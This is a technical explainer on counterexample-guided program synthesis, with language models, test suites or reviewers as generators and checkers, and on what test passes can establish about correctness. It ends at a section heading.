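# Counterexample-guided program synthesis with tests and reviewers as checkers: when the loop converges and when it stalls

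## How a generate-and-refute loop works

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for constructing computer programs automatically. One component proposes a program, and another searches for an input on which it fails. If the search finds one, the first component must take that input into account in its next proposal. The method grew out of formal verification, which proves mathematically that programs behave as they should, and in its original form a successful run ends with such a proof. Many people now run a looser version with a language model. The model writes a function, a test suite runs it, and a failing test goes into the next prompt. This repeats until all the tests pass or someone stops the loop.

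### The parts and the steps

The *specification* defines what the program must do. It can be a logical formula, a slow program that everyone trusts, or an idea that exists only in the mind of the person who wants the program. The *generator* proposes programs, called *candidates*, and the *checker* accepts or rejects each one. (Much of the literature calls the generator a learner or synthesizer, and the checker an oracle or verifier.) A *counterexample* is a specific input or behaviour on which a candidate violates the specification. Suppose the specification requires a function that sorts a list and keeps every item. A candidate that drops duplicates turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, so the list 2, 2, 1 is a counterexample.

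The loop then runs as follows:

1. Start with a set of stored inputs, which may be empty or hold one random input.
2. The generator looks for a candidate that behaves correctly on every stored input.
3. If no such candidate exists, the loop stops and reports failure.
4. Otherwise the checker searches for an input on which the candidate violates the specification.
5. If the checker finds none, the loop accepts the candidate and stops.
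6. If it finds one, that counterexample joins the stored inputs and the loop returns to step 2.

One proposal followed by one check is a *round*. The word "inductive" refers to step 2, where the generator generalizes from a few cases. The checker then tests whether the generalization holds. The procedure can be fast because an input that refutes one candidate is stored and constrains every later one. Researchers on the University of Washington's *Program Synthesis* project estimate that, for ordinary sequential programs, a single input rules out about 90 percent of the incorrect candidates.

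The loop can also stop at step 3, because the generator searches only a restricted set of programs. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) explains that the whole procedure fails when no program in that set fits the stored examples. The usual remedy, according to a University of Washington lecture on the method, is to widen the set.

If the checker finds no counterexample in step 5, the meaning of that result depends on the type of query. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two types that a generator can send to a checker. A *correctness query* returns a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so a reply without one establishes that the candidate is right. A *counterexample query* returns one only if the checker finds it. A checker that can answer correctness queries is a *complete checker*. Test suites and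 human reviewers can usually answer only counterexample queries. They are *black-box checkers*, which give a verdict without a proof or a view of their inner workings.

### Origin in program sketching

The loop in this form dates from 2006, when *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, presented a programming language called SKETCH. A sketch is a partial program in which the programmer writes the overall structure and leaves a hole, marked `??`, wherever a detail is too fiddly to work out by hand. The specification is a complete *reference program*, which computes the right answer in an obvious and usually slow way. The synthesizer has to fill the holes so that the two programs agree on every input.

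One SKETCH example isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The reference program goes through the bits one at a time until it reaches a zero. The sketch is a single line, `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`. This is about as much as a programmer might remember of the trick, which uses addition, negation and a bitwise "and". SKETCH fills the `??` holes with 0 and 1.

In logical notation the task is to satisfy

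∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

where P is the reference program, S is the sketch, c stands for the values in the holes and x for the input. Some choice of c has to work for all x. The "for all" is the hard part, since even a modest program has far too many inputs to go through. Solar-Lezama and colleagues divided the work between two SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a formula makes the formula true. One solver found hole values that worked on the inputs collected so far, beginning with a single random input. The other looked for an input on which the completed sketch and the reference program disagreed. In their case study, one round of the AES encryption standard, the holes amounted to 32,768 bits of lookup table. The loop needed 655 iterations and a little over an hour, and the resulting cipher took less than 10 percent longer to run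 than a hand-optimized one.

Sketching came slightly earlier, from StreamBit, a system for writing ciphers. Programmers had to express their ideas in StreamBit as rewrite rules, and only one of its developers could write non-trivial sketches that way. The name CEGIS was in print by 2008, when *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík) extended the algorithm to concurrent programs.

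### What an SMT solver does

Later systems often use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver as the checker. Like a SAT solver, an SMT solver determines whether any values of a logical formula's variables make it true, but the formula may also contain integers, arrays, machine words and other kinds of data. The solver returns "sat" together with the values if they exist, and "unsat" if they don't. It can also return "unknown", as a tutorial from the University of Waterloo notes, in which case the candidate is neither refuted nor proved.

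To check a candidate program, the loop gives the solver a formula stating that there is an input on which the candidate violates the specification. If the solver returns "sat", it also supplies such an input, which is the counterexample. If it returns "unsat", no such input exists. This proves the candidate correct because the solver has reasoned about the whole formula by case analysis and deduction, rather than running the program on a sample of inputs.

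To check whether two functions are equivalent, a solver should look for an input on which they differ. Slides for the University of Washington's *Advanced program analysis* lecture compare a function that adds two numbers with one that multiplies them. A solver looking for an input on which they agree returns 2 and 2, which establishes agreement only on that input. When it looks for a difference instead, it will find a pair such as 1 and 1, where the sum is 2 and the product is 1.

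Even an "unsat" result rules out only the counterexamples that the formula can express. De Moura and Bjørner, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, give the example of a binary search that finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the result. With ordinary integers, the midpoint always lies within the range. On a machine with 32-bit integers, two ends of 2³⁰ add up to 2³¹, which the machine treats as a negative number, and the program reads outside its array. A solver finds this counterexample only if the formula models machine words rather than ordinary integers. The formula usually limits the size of the inputs as well. Solar-Lezama (2012) states in *Program sketching* that SKETCH guarantees correctness only for inputs up to a chosen bound.

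### One hole, two checkers

The small sketch `return x > ??` is enough to show the whole loop. The input x and the threshold that fills the hole `??` are both whole numbers from 0 to 15. The reference program returns true when x is at least 10, so the correct threshold is 9. The generator receives only the stored inputs and the reference program's answers on them. It alternates between proposing the smallest and the largest threshold that fits all of those answers.

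With a solver as the checker, a run can go like this:

| Round | Thresholds that fit the stored inputs | Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate returns | Reference returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | x > 0 | 5 | true | false |
| 2 | 5 to 15 | x > 15 | 12 | false | true |
| 3 | 5 to 11 | x > 5 | 9 | true | false |
| 4 | 9 to 11 | x > 11 | 10 | false | true |
| 5 | 9 only | x > 9 | none exists | – | – |

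The first counterexample, input 5, rules out five candidates at once, although the generator has proposed only one of them. The answer for 5 should be false, but every threshold below 5 gives true. In round 5, the solver checks whether "x > 9" and "x is at least 10" give different results for any x from 0 to 15. None does, so the solver returns "unsat", and the threshold is right for all sixteen inputs.

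The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the checker returns. The inputs 9 and 10 determine the threshold between them, so a checker that returned those two first would have finished in three rounds. If the generator always tries the smallest threshold left and the checker always returns the smallest counterexample, the loop moves up one threshold at a time and needs ten rounds. Solar-Lezama built the method on the hope that real sketches resemble the faster case, with a few inputs covering all the corner cases. He called this an empirical hypothesis, and the convergence theorems do not depend on it.

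The checker can also use three fixed tests instead of a solver. The expected outputs are false for inputs 2 and 7 and true for input 13, and all three are correct. The generator works as before, and the checker runs the tests in order and returns the first that fails.

| Round | Thresholds that fit the stored inputs | Candidate | Failing test | Candidate returns | Test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
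| 1 | 0 to 15 | x > 0 | 2 | true | false |
| 2 | 2 to 15 | x > 15 | 13 | false | true |
| 3 | 2 to 12 | x > 2 | 7 | true | false |
| 4 | 7 to 12 | x > 12 | none of the three | – | – |

The loop stops and outputs `return x > 12`, which gives the wrong answer on 10, 11 and 12. Every part of the loop worked as intended, but six thresholds pass all three tests, and the checker can't distinguish the correct one from the five wrong ones. Sixteen tests would have made a complete checker here because there are only sixteen possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many for any test suite to cover. Whether passing a smaller number of tests supports a statistical claim depends on how the tests were chosen.

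### Convergence, acceptance and two kinds of error

The run with the solver *converged*, meaning that it settled on a program that meets the specification. Jha and Seshia define convergence similarly, requiring the generator's output to be correct and unchanging from some point on. The run with three tests ended only in *acceptance*, meaning that a candidate passed the checker. When the checker is complete, acceptance establishes correctness, so the distinction hardly matters. With any other checker, a loop can accept a program without having converged, and nothing inside the loop shows which has happened.

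A *false acceptance* occurs when the checker passes a program that violates the specification, as the tests did with `x > 12`. A *false alarm* occurs when it rejects a program that meets the specification. Suppose someone misremembers the rule as "at least 9" and adds a fourth test in which input 9 should give true. The correct program, `x > 9`, now fails. The loop stores the bad test like any other counterexample, and the test rules out every threshold from 9 upwards. Together with the three sound tests, it leaves only 7 and 8. Both are wrong, so a false acceptance is now certain if the generator proposes only programs that fit its stored counterexamples. Jha and Seshia set this problem aside by assuming that the checker answers every query correctly, which is reasonable for a solver but much less so for a tired reviewer.

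### Replacing the generator and the checker

Current loops often use a language model as the generator, where the classical design uses a solver. In *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (2023), a language model proposed plans and an SMT solver checked them, so an accepted plan still came with a formal guarantee. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) reported that counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved the regular expressions (patterns for matching text) that language models wrote, especially when the counterexamples came in clusters.

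Using a language model changes step 2. A solver treats each stored input as a constraint and cannot return a candidate that breaks one. A language model receives the same inputs as text in a prompt, and its next program may still fail on them. After round 3 of the solver run above, a model might well propose `x > 13`, which handles the newest counterexample, 9, but fails on 12, which the previous candidate got right. A failure on a check that an earlier candidate passed is called a *regression*. The loop has reached a *stall* when regressions or repeated mistakes continue and further rounds no longer bring it closer to an accepted program.

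The checker is often a test suite or a person, which the classical literature allowed for early on. Solar-Lezama pointed out that any procedure able to produce a counterexample can be plugged into the loop, including automated test generation, and Jha and Seshia mention that the oracle is sometimes a human user. Steps 4 and 5 work as before, but passing the checker no longer proves that the program is correct.

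Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) combined both changes in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. They asked a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write heuristics, functions that estimate how far a situation in a planning problem is from the goal. A good heuristic lets a simple search reach the goal by always moving to a situation with a lower estimate. The checker searched a finite set of training problems for a situation from which no move lowered the estimate. When it found one, the model received that situation, its estimate and the estimates of every situation reachable from it in one move, along with all earlier attempts and the reasons they had failed. Across thirty runs in ten planning domains, the model needed 3.4 candidates on average, while the best earlier method generated a fixed 25 and kept the one that did best.

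Pereira and colleagues write that a domain "converges" once a heuristic passes the full training set, which this report calls acceptance. The training set is finite, and the checker counted a problem as passed if it had found no fault after 30 seconds, so the evidence that the heuristics were good in general came from 900 further problems, mostly much larger, that were not used in the loop. These were *hidden tests*, which are used only to judge the final program and whose results never reach the generator. The accepted heuristics led straight to the goal on virtually all of them.

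## What the loop guarantees, and on what assumptions

The classical loop ends with a correct program if five assumptions hold. The short proof shows which part of this guarantee depends on which assumption, so anyone who replaces the solver with a test suite or a reviewer can work out which parts still hold.

### The proof for a finite class

Let C be the set of all programs that the generator can propose, and |C| the number of programs in it. For the sketch `return x > ??` with thresholds from 0 to 15, |C| is 16. The assumptions are:

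1. C is finite.
2. C contains at least one correct program.
3. The generator proposes only candidates that behave correctly on every stored counterexample.
4. The checker's answers are correct. The candidate really does fail on each counterexample, and the expected output stored with it is right.
5. The checker is complete, so it finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

Call a program a survivor if it behaves correctly on all the counterexamples stored so far. At the start the store is empty, so all |C| programs are survivors. When the checker refutes a candidate, that candidate fails on the new counterexample and stops being a survivor. The loop never discards a counterexample, so the candidate can't become a survivor again. Each refutation therefore removes at least one program, so at most |C| − t survive after t refutations.

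A correct program behaves correctly on every input, so no counterexample can remove it. At least one survivor therefore always remains, so |C| − t is at least 1 and the loop has at most |C| − 1 refutations. After the last refutation, the generator proposes a survivor and the checker accepts it. Because the checker is complete, the accepted program is correct.

Some loops need all |C| − 1 refutations. If the reference program returns false for every input from 0 to 15, the correct threshold is 15. A loop that always picks the smallest remaining threshold and the smallest counterexample reaches it only after 15 refutations.

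The loop also can't have more refutations than there are possible inputs, because each candidate already behaves correctly on the stored inputs, so each counterexample must be a new one. Solar-Lezama measured a case close to this limit, using a sketch that added two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table. The synthesizer had to fill in every entry of the table. Each counterexample revealed one entry, and the loop took about 240 rounds for 256 possible pairs.

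The same reasoning applies to a fixed test suite. If assumptions 3 and 4 hold, twenty tests can refute at most twenty candidates. If a loop fails thirty times on those tests, either the generator is producing candidates that fail tests it has already seen, or the tests give different results between runs.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

In the threshold example the correct program is `x > 9`. The table drops one assumption in each row and keeps the other four.

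| Assumption dropped | Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class | Inputs and thresholds can be any whole number from 0 up. The class also contains a program that always returns false, and this is now the correct one. | The generator tries x > 0, x > 1, x > 2 and so on. The counterexamples 1, 2, 3 and so on remove one candidate each, and the loop never ends. |
| Correct program in the class | Input 0 must also give true. | Every threshold gives false for 0. Once 0 is in the store nothing survives, and the loop reports failure. |
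| Candidates fit all stored counterexamples | The generator looks only at the newest counterexample. | It proposes x > 0, which fails on 5, then x > 15, which fails on 12, then x > 0 again, without end. |
| Correct answers | The store wrongly records that input 9 should give true. | This removes x > 9. All the other thresholds are wrong, so the checker refutes them too, and the loop reports failure although the class contained a correct program. |
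| Complete checker | The checker runs only the tests for 2, 7 and 13. | The loop can accept x > 12. |

The loop ends because the class is finite, the generator respects the stored counterexamples and each counterexample removes the candidate it refutes. It returns a program, not a failure report, because the class contains a correct program and no false answer removes it. The checker's completeness is needed only to conclude that an accepted program is correct. A loop that uses a test suite as its checker and a solver as its generator therefore still ends within the limit on rounds, but its program is guaranteed only to pass the tests. If the generator is a language model, assumption 3 also fails, and the limit on rounds no longer holds.

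The loop may never stop if the class of programs is infinite and contains no correct program. In a finite class without a correct program, the loop runs out of candidates and reports this. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sketch whose only hole is a whole number in which bit i must equal i mod 2 for every i. The sketch has no solution because no whole number has infinitely many 1s among its bits. But if the hole has no upper limit, some number always fits the inputs seen so far, and the loop goes on forever.

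Assumption 4 can fail in two ways. A wrong expected output can remove the correct program, as in the table. A flaky test, which sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the program, can reject a program without removing it from the candidates. For example, if the test for input 12 times out on `x > 9`, the loop stores the fact that 12 should give true. `x > 9` already satisfies this, so the generator may propose it again. Limits on the number of refutations don't cover this kind, because it eliminates no program.

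Jha and Seshia exclude such errors by assumption, but learning theorists have studied unreliable teachers. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, the learner chooses an input and asks for the correct output, but a random share of the answers never arrives. The program to be learned is a monotone DNF formula, a list of alternative conditions, each requiring certain variables to be true. Even if half the answers are missing, the algorithm identifies the formula exactly, with an expected number of queries on the order of mn² for m conditions and n variables. It can also handle some one-sided errors. CEGIS does not tolerate errors, because it treats every stored answer as final.

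According to the same work, this task takes exponential time if the learner can only submit complete formulas and receive counterexamples. That is a good reason to let the generator request the correct output for inputs it chooses, if the checker can supply it. A reference program can do this easily, but a fixed test suite contains the correct outputs only for its own tests.

### Converging without knowing it

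A correctness query that returns no counterexample shows that the candidate is correct, whereas a counterexample query that returns none may have missed a fault. Jha and Seshia build their theory of CEGIS on the counterexample query, the weaker of the two. For some specifications, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but any counterexample the checker finds still proves the candidate wrong.

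In their model, a program is a set of behaviours, numbered in order of some measure of size, such as execution length. The specification is the set of permitted behaviours, called the target. A counterexample is a behaviour that belongs to the candidate but not to the target. A candidate whose behaviours are all permitted therefore produces no counterexample, even if it lacks other behaviours in the target. To correct such candidates, the generator also receives a stream of correct examples that eventually includes every behaviour in the target.

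Jha and Seshia use a definition of convergence called *convergence in the limit*, which comes from earlier work on learning languages from examples. It requires the output to be correct and stay the same from some round on, but, as they point out, the loop doesn't have to detect that this has happened.

Suppose the target is "all n above 9", and the generator always guesses "all n from m up", where m is the smallest correct example so far. If the stream begins 50, 12, 31, 10, the guesses start at 50, 12, 12 and 10. The fourth guess is right, and no later example will change it. But the examples so far don't establish this, because the same four would also fit "all n above 4", with 5 still to come. The checker doesn't establish it either, because all four guesses lie inside the target, so it finds no counterexample to any of them, even the three wrong ones.

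If the program has stayed unchanged for ten rounds in a loop with a reviewer, the loop may have converged, or the reviewer may not have found the next fault yet.

### Infinite classes and bounded checkers

Elimination alone gives no guarantee when the class is infinite, and a language model that can write programs of almost any length comes close to that case. Whether the loop can still converge depends on the counterexamples that the checker returns and on how much the generator remembers. Jha and Seshia compare four kinds of counterexample:

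- *Arbitrary*: any number that refutes the candidate.
- *Minimal*: the smallest number that refutes it.
- *Constant-bounded*: only numbers below a fixed limit B. Bounded model checking works like this, because it searches for faulty executions up to a chosen length.
- *Positive-bounded*: only numbers smaller than the largest correct example so far. This models the practice of simulating a system for as long as its longest known good run, or of making small changes to correct executions in the hope of exposing a bug.

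A generator with unlimited memory keeps every example and counterexample. One with finite memory keeps only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information. Jha and Seshia then ask which families of targets each combination can converge on, regardless of speed. They report these results:

| Counterexamples | Unlimited memory, compared with arbitrary | Finite memory, compared with arbitrary |
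|---|---|---|
| Minimal | equally powerful | equally powerful |
| Constant-bounded | strictly weaker | strictly weaker |
| Positive-bounded | strictly weaker | neither is stronger: each handles families that the other can't |

Asking the checker for a minimal counterexample, the simplest failing input, can save rounds, but it doesn't let the loop synthesize any additional programs, because the generator can find that input itself. Suppose the checker refutes a candidate with the number 40. The generator can then submit each smaller member of the candidate as a one-element set, in increasing order. The first set that the checker refutes contains the smallest counterexample. If it refutes none of them, 40 is the smallest. This takes at most 40 extra queries.

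Limits on counterexample size are more serious. For constant-bounded checkers, Jha and Seshia use the family "all n above i". If the limit B is 100, the checker can return only numbers below 100. Neither "all n above 200" nor "all n above 300" contains any of those numbers, so the checker's possible answers to any candidate are the same for both targets. If the target is "all n above 300", the candidate "all n above 200" is wrong on every number from 201 to 300, but the checker finds no counterexample.

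The family "all n up to i" does the same for positive-bounded checkers. If the target is "all n up to 50", every correct example is at most 50 and every counterexample is at least 51. The checker searches only below the largest correct example, so it never returns a counterexample, even for the candidate "all n up to 1000".

Both examples concern only the checker's answers. In Jha and Seshia's full model, the generator also eventually receives every correct example, and these alone would be enough, because the smallest identifies i in the first family and the largest identifies it in the second. The published proofs don't account for this, so the two families show what a bounded checker can't distinguish but don't quite establish the theorems as stated. In practice, the checker's limits are what matter, since few real loops have an endless supply of correct examples.

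The result for positive-bounded counterexamples with finite memory is an exception, because a restriction on the checker appears to help. Jha and Seshia construct a family in which the early examples are all powers of 2. Some targets are infinite. Others are finite, and an example equal to a power of 2 multiplied by 3 eventually identifies these. The generator then needs all the earlier examples, which are no longer in its memory. To recover them, it submits the sets {9}, {27}, {81} and so on, which are never part of any target. A positive-bounded checker refutes such a set only if a larger correct example has already appeared, so the first set it fails to refute gives an upper bound on the earlier examples. The generator can then test every smaller power of 2 separately. This use of the checker in place of memory gives no advantage when memory is unlimited, and it is hardly a reason to choose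 a weaker checker.

Jha and Seshia's definition suggests that a fixed test suite is at most a constant-bounded checker, because it can't return a counterexample larger than its largest input. This is an inference, since they prove nothing about fixed test suites. A fixed suite is usually much weaker than a constant-bounded checker, because it also skips most of the inputs below that limit. If the longest list in the tests for a sorting function has 1,000 items, the suite can't tell a correct function from one that fails only on lists of 1,001 items. Adding a longer list raises the limit, but for every finite suite there is a faulty program that fails only on larger inputs.

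The bound on SKETCH's inputs was a limit of the same kind, and often a low one. For most of the integer benchmarks, Solar-Lezama checked all inputs from 0 to 8. The resulting programs were correct in general, but he could confirm this only by examining them by hand. Later versions had a higher default. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives a range from 0 to 31 for integer inputs, with no negative numbers. Unlike a test suite, the solver covers every input within those limits.

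### How many counterexamples the loop needs

A guarantee of at most |C| − 1 refutations is of little practical use when C contains 2³⁰⁰ programs. A better measure is how many examples it takes to single out one program when someone chooses the examples well. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied a helpful teacher who shows a learner inputs together with their correct outputs. A *teaching sequence* for a program c is a list of such examples that c fits and no other program in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the program that is hardest to teach:

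TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over teaching sequences T for c of |T|)

The teaching dimension of the sixteen thresholds is 2. Identifying the program `x > 9` takes two examples, "9 gives false" and "10 gives true". Identifying the threshold at either end takes only one.

Jha and Seshia show that the number of examples required to identify any program in a finite class is at least the teaching dimension. With fewer examples, there is some target for which at least one other program would still fit, and the generator might choose it. The generator can propose the right program in the first round by luck, so the bound applies to the number of examples needed to guarantee success, whichever fitting program the generator picks.

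A generator with a suitable order of preference can need fewer counterexamples. Suppose it always proposes the largest surviving threshold. It begins with `x > 15`, and the checker replies that 10 should give true. The largest threshold left is 9, which is correct. One counterexample is enough, although the teaching dimension is 2, because the checker's acceptance supplies the missing information. Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021), in *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, prove that a well-chosen order also reduces the number of best-case counterexamples needed from two to one for a larger class of programs, which compare one of several coordinates with a threshold.

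Goldman and Kearns also give bounds on the teaching dimension itself, which Jha and Seshia use in the form

VC(C) / log|C| ≤ TD(C) ≤ |C| − 1

VC(C) is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the programs in the class can produce every possible combination of true and false. Producing every combination on d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ programs, so VC(C) is at most log₂|C|. The left-hand side is therefore at most 1, which makes the lower bound almost uninformative.

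The upper bound is more informative because a simple class reaches it. One program in the class returns true on every input, and each of the others returns false only on one input of its own. To teach the all-true program, the teacher has to show every input, since each example rules out only one of the others. Likewise, if a bug can affect any single input and nothing else, only a test of every input can show that a program has no bug. Goldman and Kearns add that removing the all-true program lowers the teaching dimension to 1, because the one input on which each remaining program returns false is enough to identify it. A single program can therefore make a class hard to learn, and in this example it is the program without a bug.

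Jha and Seshia prove that finding the fewest queries for a given problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P equals NP. They start from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together include every element. The elements are the wrong programs, and each input stands for the set of wrong programs it refutes, so choosing the fewest inputs that refute all the wrong programs is a set cover problem. We should therefore not expect a checker to pick the best possible counterexamples in practice.

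Random counterexamples are enough to make the loop fast. Take a class of n programs, each of which returns true on a different one of n inputs. If the generator proposes the program for input 3 and the right one is for input 8, the two differ only on 3 and 8. A checker that picks the least informative counterexample always returns the candidate's own input, here 3, which rules out only that candidate, so it can force n − 1 rounds. A checker that chooses at random returns 8 half the time, which identifies the right program. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) proves that, with random counterexamples, its algorithm identifies any program in any finite class of n programs after at most log₂ n proposals on average.

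Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, extended the result to all *symmetric* checkers, meaning those that would choose the same counterexample if the candidate and the correct program were swapped. A test suite that always runs in the same order and stops at the first failure is symmetric, because it returns the first test input on which the two programs differ. For finite classes, the expected number of rounds is then proportional to the *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of yes-or-no questions one can ask about a program's outputs, each chosen based on the earlier answers, such that every sequence of answers fits some program in the class. It is at most log₂|C|, and for the sixteen thresholds it is 4.

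The guarantee depends on the generator as well. The slow run through the thresholds, one step at a time, had a symmetric checker, since the smallest counterexample is the first in a fixed order. The generator caused the delay by always proposing the smallest threshold left. If it proposes one near the middle instead, any counterexample removes about half the survivors, and with the same checker the loop finds `x > 9` in three rounds:

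| Round | Surviving thresholds | Candidate | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | x > 8 | 9 should give false |
| 2 | 9 to 15 | x > 12 | 10 should give true |
| 3 | 9 only | x > 9 | none exists |

Braverman and colleagues prove that a good strategy exists for every finite class, but it requires the generator to know how the checker chooses counterexamples and to weigh all the surviving programs against each other. No language model does this when it writes its next attempt. If the checker returns the failing input without the correct output, and there are k possible outputs, their bound grows by a factor of about k log k. For infinite classes no such bound exists, even with random counterexamples.

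### Why a few inputs often suffice

None of these theorems explains why SKETCH usually finished after a handful of rounds. Solar-Lezama explains it with the empirical hypothesis on which he built the method, the *bounded observation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, each sketch has a small set of inputs E that represents the whole range of inputs, so any way of filling the holes that works on E works on every input. His example is a method that removes an element from a doubly linked list. Besides the ordinary case of removing an element from the middle, only a few cases can go wrong: removing the first element, the last element, or the only element. A candidate that handles all of these cases is very probably right.

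This claim is about the programs people write, so the evidence has to come from measurements. Solar-Lezama ran 30 benchmarks several times each, with different random choices. The number of rounds had a standard deviation of more than 2 in only five of them, which suggests that it depends much more on the problem than on luck. The number of rounds also grew with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates. The fitted line rises by about one round for every fifteen doublings of the number of candidates and accounts for two thirds of the variation. Course notes from the University of Washington give a small example, a sketch of the function that returns the sign of a number. The sketch has 243 possible completions, and the counterexamples 5 and −3 were enough to find a correct one.

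These results probably make the hypothesis look stronger than it is. Solar-Lezama chose benchmarks that the synthesizer could solve in less than 15 minutes, and a problem that needs thousands of counterexamples would rarely be solved that quickly. The table for adding 4-bit numbers is a clear exception to the hypothesis, because its 256 entries are unrelated and no small set of inputs can represent them all. Programs with long lists of unrelated special cases, such as tax rules or country codes, are likely to behave the same way.

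The way the loop records a counterexample can also limit how many candidates it rules out. Solar-Lezama's 2018 notes describe a sketch that has to put three operations in the right order: add 10, double, add 1. One wrong candidate doubles first, then adds 10, then adds 1. In a version of the sketch that seemed efficient, the counterexample contained both the input and the intermediate values this candidate had computed. If the generator then swapped the two additions, the result was just as wrong, but the recorded values no longer matched, so the counterexample didn't apply. Each counterexample therefore ruled out very few candidates. The remedy was to store only the input and recompute the intermediate values for every new candidate. In a loop with tests, the equivalent is to keep the failing input and the expected output as a test that any program can run, rather than a log of how one attempt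 failed.

The hypothesis also assumes that the checker can find the inputs in E. A solver searches the whole range and returns a corner case when a candidate gets it wrong, so nobody has to think of it beforehand. A fixed test suite contains only the cases that its writers thought of or happened to sample. For the linked list, four well-chosen tests may be as good as a proof, but a method that crashes when removing the first element could pass a thousand tests that only remove elements from the middle.

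## What passing tests can establish

A program that passes its tests is right on the inputs that the tests used. Any conclusion about other inputs needs a further assumption, either about how the tester chose the inputs or about the faults that the program could have. Four kinds of checker differ in the assumption they need and in what they cost:

| Checker | Faults it can find | What a pass establishes | Main cost |
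|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Faults on the inputs in the suite | The program is right on those inputs | Someone has to work out each expected output |
| Comparison with a reference program | Any difference that the search happens to reach | The search found no difference | A second program, which must itself be right |
| Random or property-based testing | Faults that the sampled inputs trigger | An upper limit on the failure rate, for the distribution sampled | Many runs and a realistic source of inputs |
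| Solver that calls black-box components | Any violation of the formula, given the components' answers | The program is correct, if those answers are | A formula for the rest of the specification, and perhaps a search that never ends |

### Fixed suites and reference programs

A fixed test suite takes little compute to run, but it can leave much of a program's behavior unchecked. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *CodeARC*. They hid the code of 1,114 short Python functions and gave language models ten inputs with their correct outputs for each. The models had to write functions that behaved the same way. Two testing tools then used each hidden function as a reference, searching for an input on which the model's version gave a different result. This technique is called differential testing.

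The strongest model in the study was o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Its first attempt fitted all ten examples on 67.6 percent of the problems but also survived the search for differences on only 38.9 percent, so about 42 percent of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. Newer models would probably write more correct programs, but the same alternatives would still fit the ten examples. Larger test suites also miss errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in five bug fixes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests was wrong.

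With a reference program, the checker can choose test inputs based on the candidate. The generator also benefits. When Wei and colleagues allowed o3-mini 30 input-output pairs instead of 10, its success rate rose from 51.3 to 56.1 percent. Extra calls to the checker also helped.

A pass still means only that the tools found no difference. As Wei and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. The tools also pick inputs that look likely to expose a difference. This makes them good at finding faults, but it also means that the number of inputs they tried can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

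Using a reference program also turns all its quirks into requirements. In one of the published runs, the hidden function checked whether a list's items were all different. The model's version compared the items in pairs. The checker rejected it because the hidden function raised an error on items that Python can't store in a set, while the model's version handled them. The model then rewrote its function to raise the error too. The rejection is correct if the goal is to reconstruct a lost program, but it is a false alarm if the goal is just a good uniqueness check. Someone who uses an old program as the reference can avoid such false alarms by first deciding which of its behaviours matter and comparing the two programs only on those.

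### Random inputs and the failure rate

Random testing can put a number on what a pass means. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, counting each input by how often it occurs. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Because 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, a program with a failure rate of ε or higher passes all n tests with probability at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the tester accepts, and solving for ε gives

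ε = ln(1/δ) / n

After n = ln(1/δ)/ε passes without a failure, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is just under 3, so 300 passes are enough to claim a failure rate below 1 percent.

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent only increases the number of tests from 300 to 691. Establishing a lower failure rate can take far more, because the number of tests grows in inverse proportion to the rate. At 95 percent confidence, it takes about 3,000 tests to establish a rate below 0.1 percent and about 3 million to establish one below one in a million. On small problems, random testing can take almost as many tests as checking every input. In the threshold example, it takes 15 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of exposing the faulty program `x > 12`, while 16 tests would cover every input.

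The bound requires no assumptions about the generator or the class of programs, so it holds for a language model as well as for a solver. But it does require fresh inputs: if the generator has already seen the tests, or has revised its program after failing them, the bound no longer applies. This is a problem for any loop that reuses its tests over many rounds.

The 95 percent is the rate at which the tests reject faulty programs, but it is easily misread as the probability that an accepted program is good. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 programs, of which 10 are correct and 990 fail on 1 percent of inputs. All 10 correct programs pass 300 tests, but so do about 49 of the faulty ones. About five out of six accepted programs are therefore faulty, even though the tests rejected 95 percent of the faulty programs.

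Random inputs are of little use without a way to judge the outputs. If there is no reference program, *property-based testing* checks a general property instead of a particular expected output. For a sorting function, the property could be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. The failure rate then measures only how often the function violates that property. If the tester leaves out the requirement that the items match, a function that always returns an empty list passes every test.

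### The distribution matters

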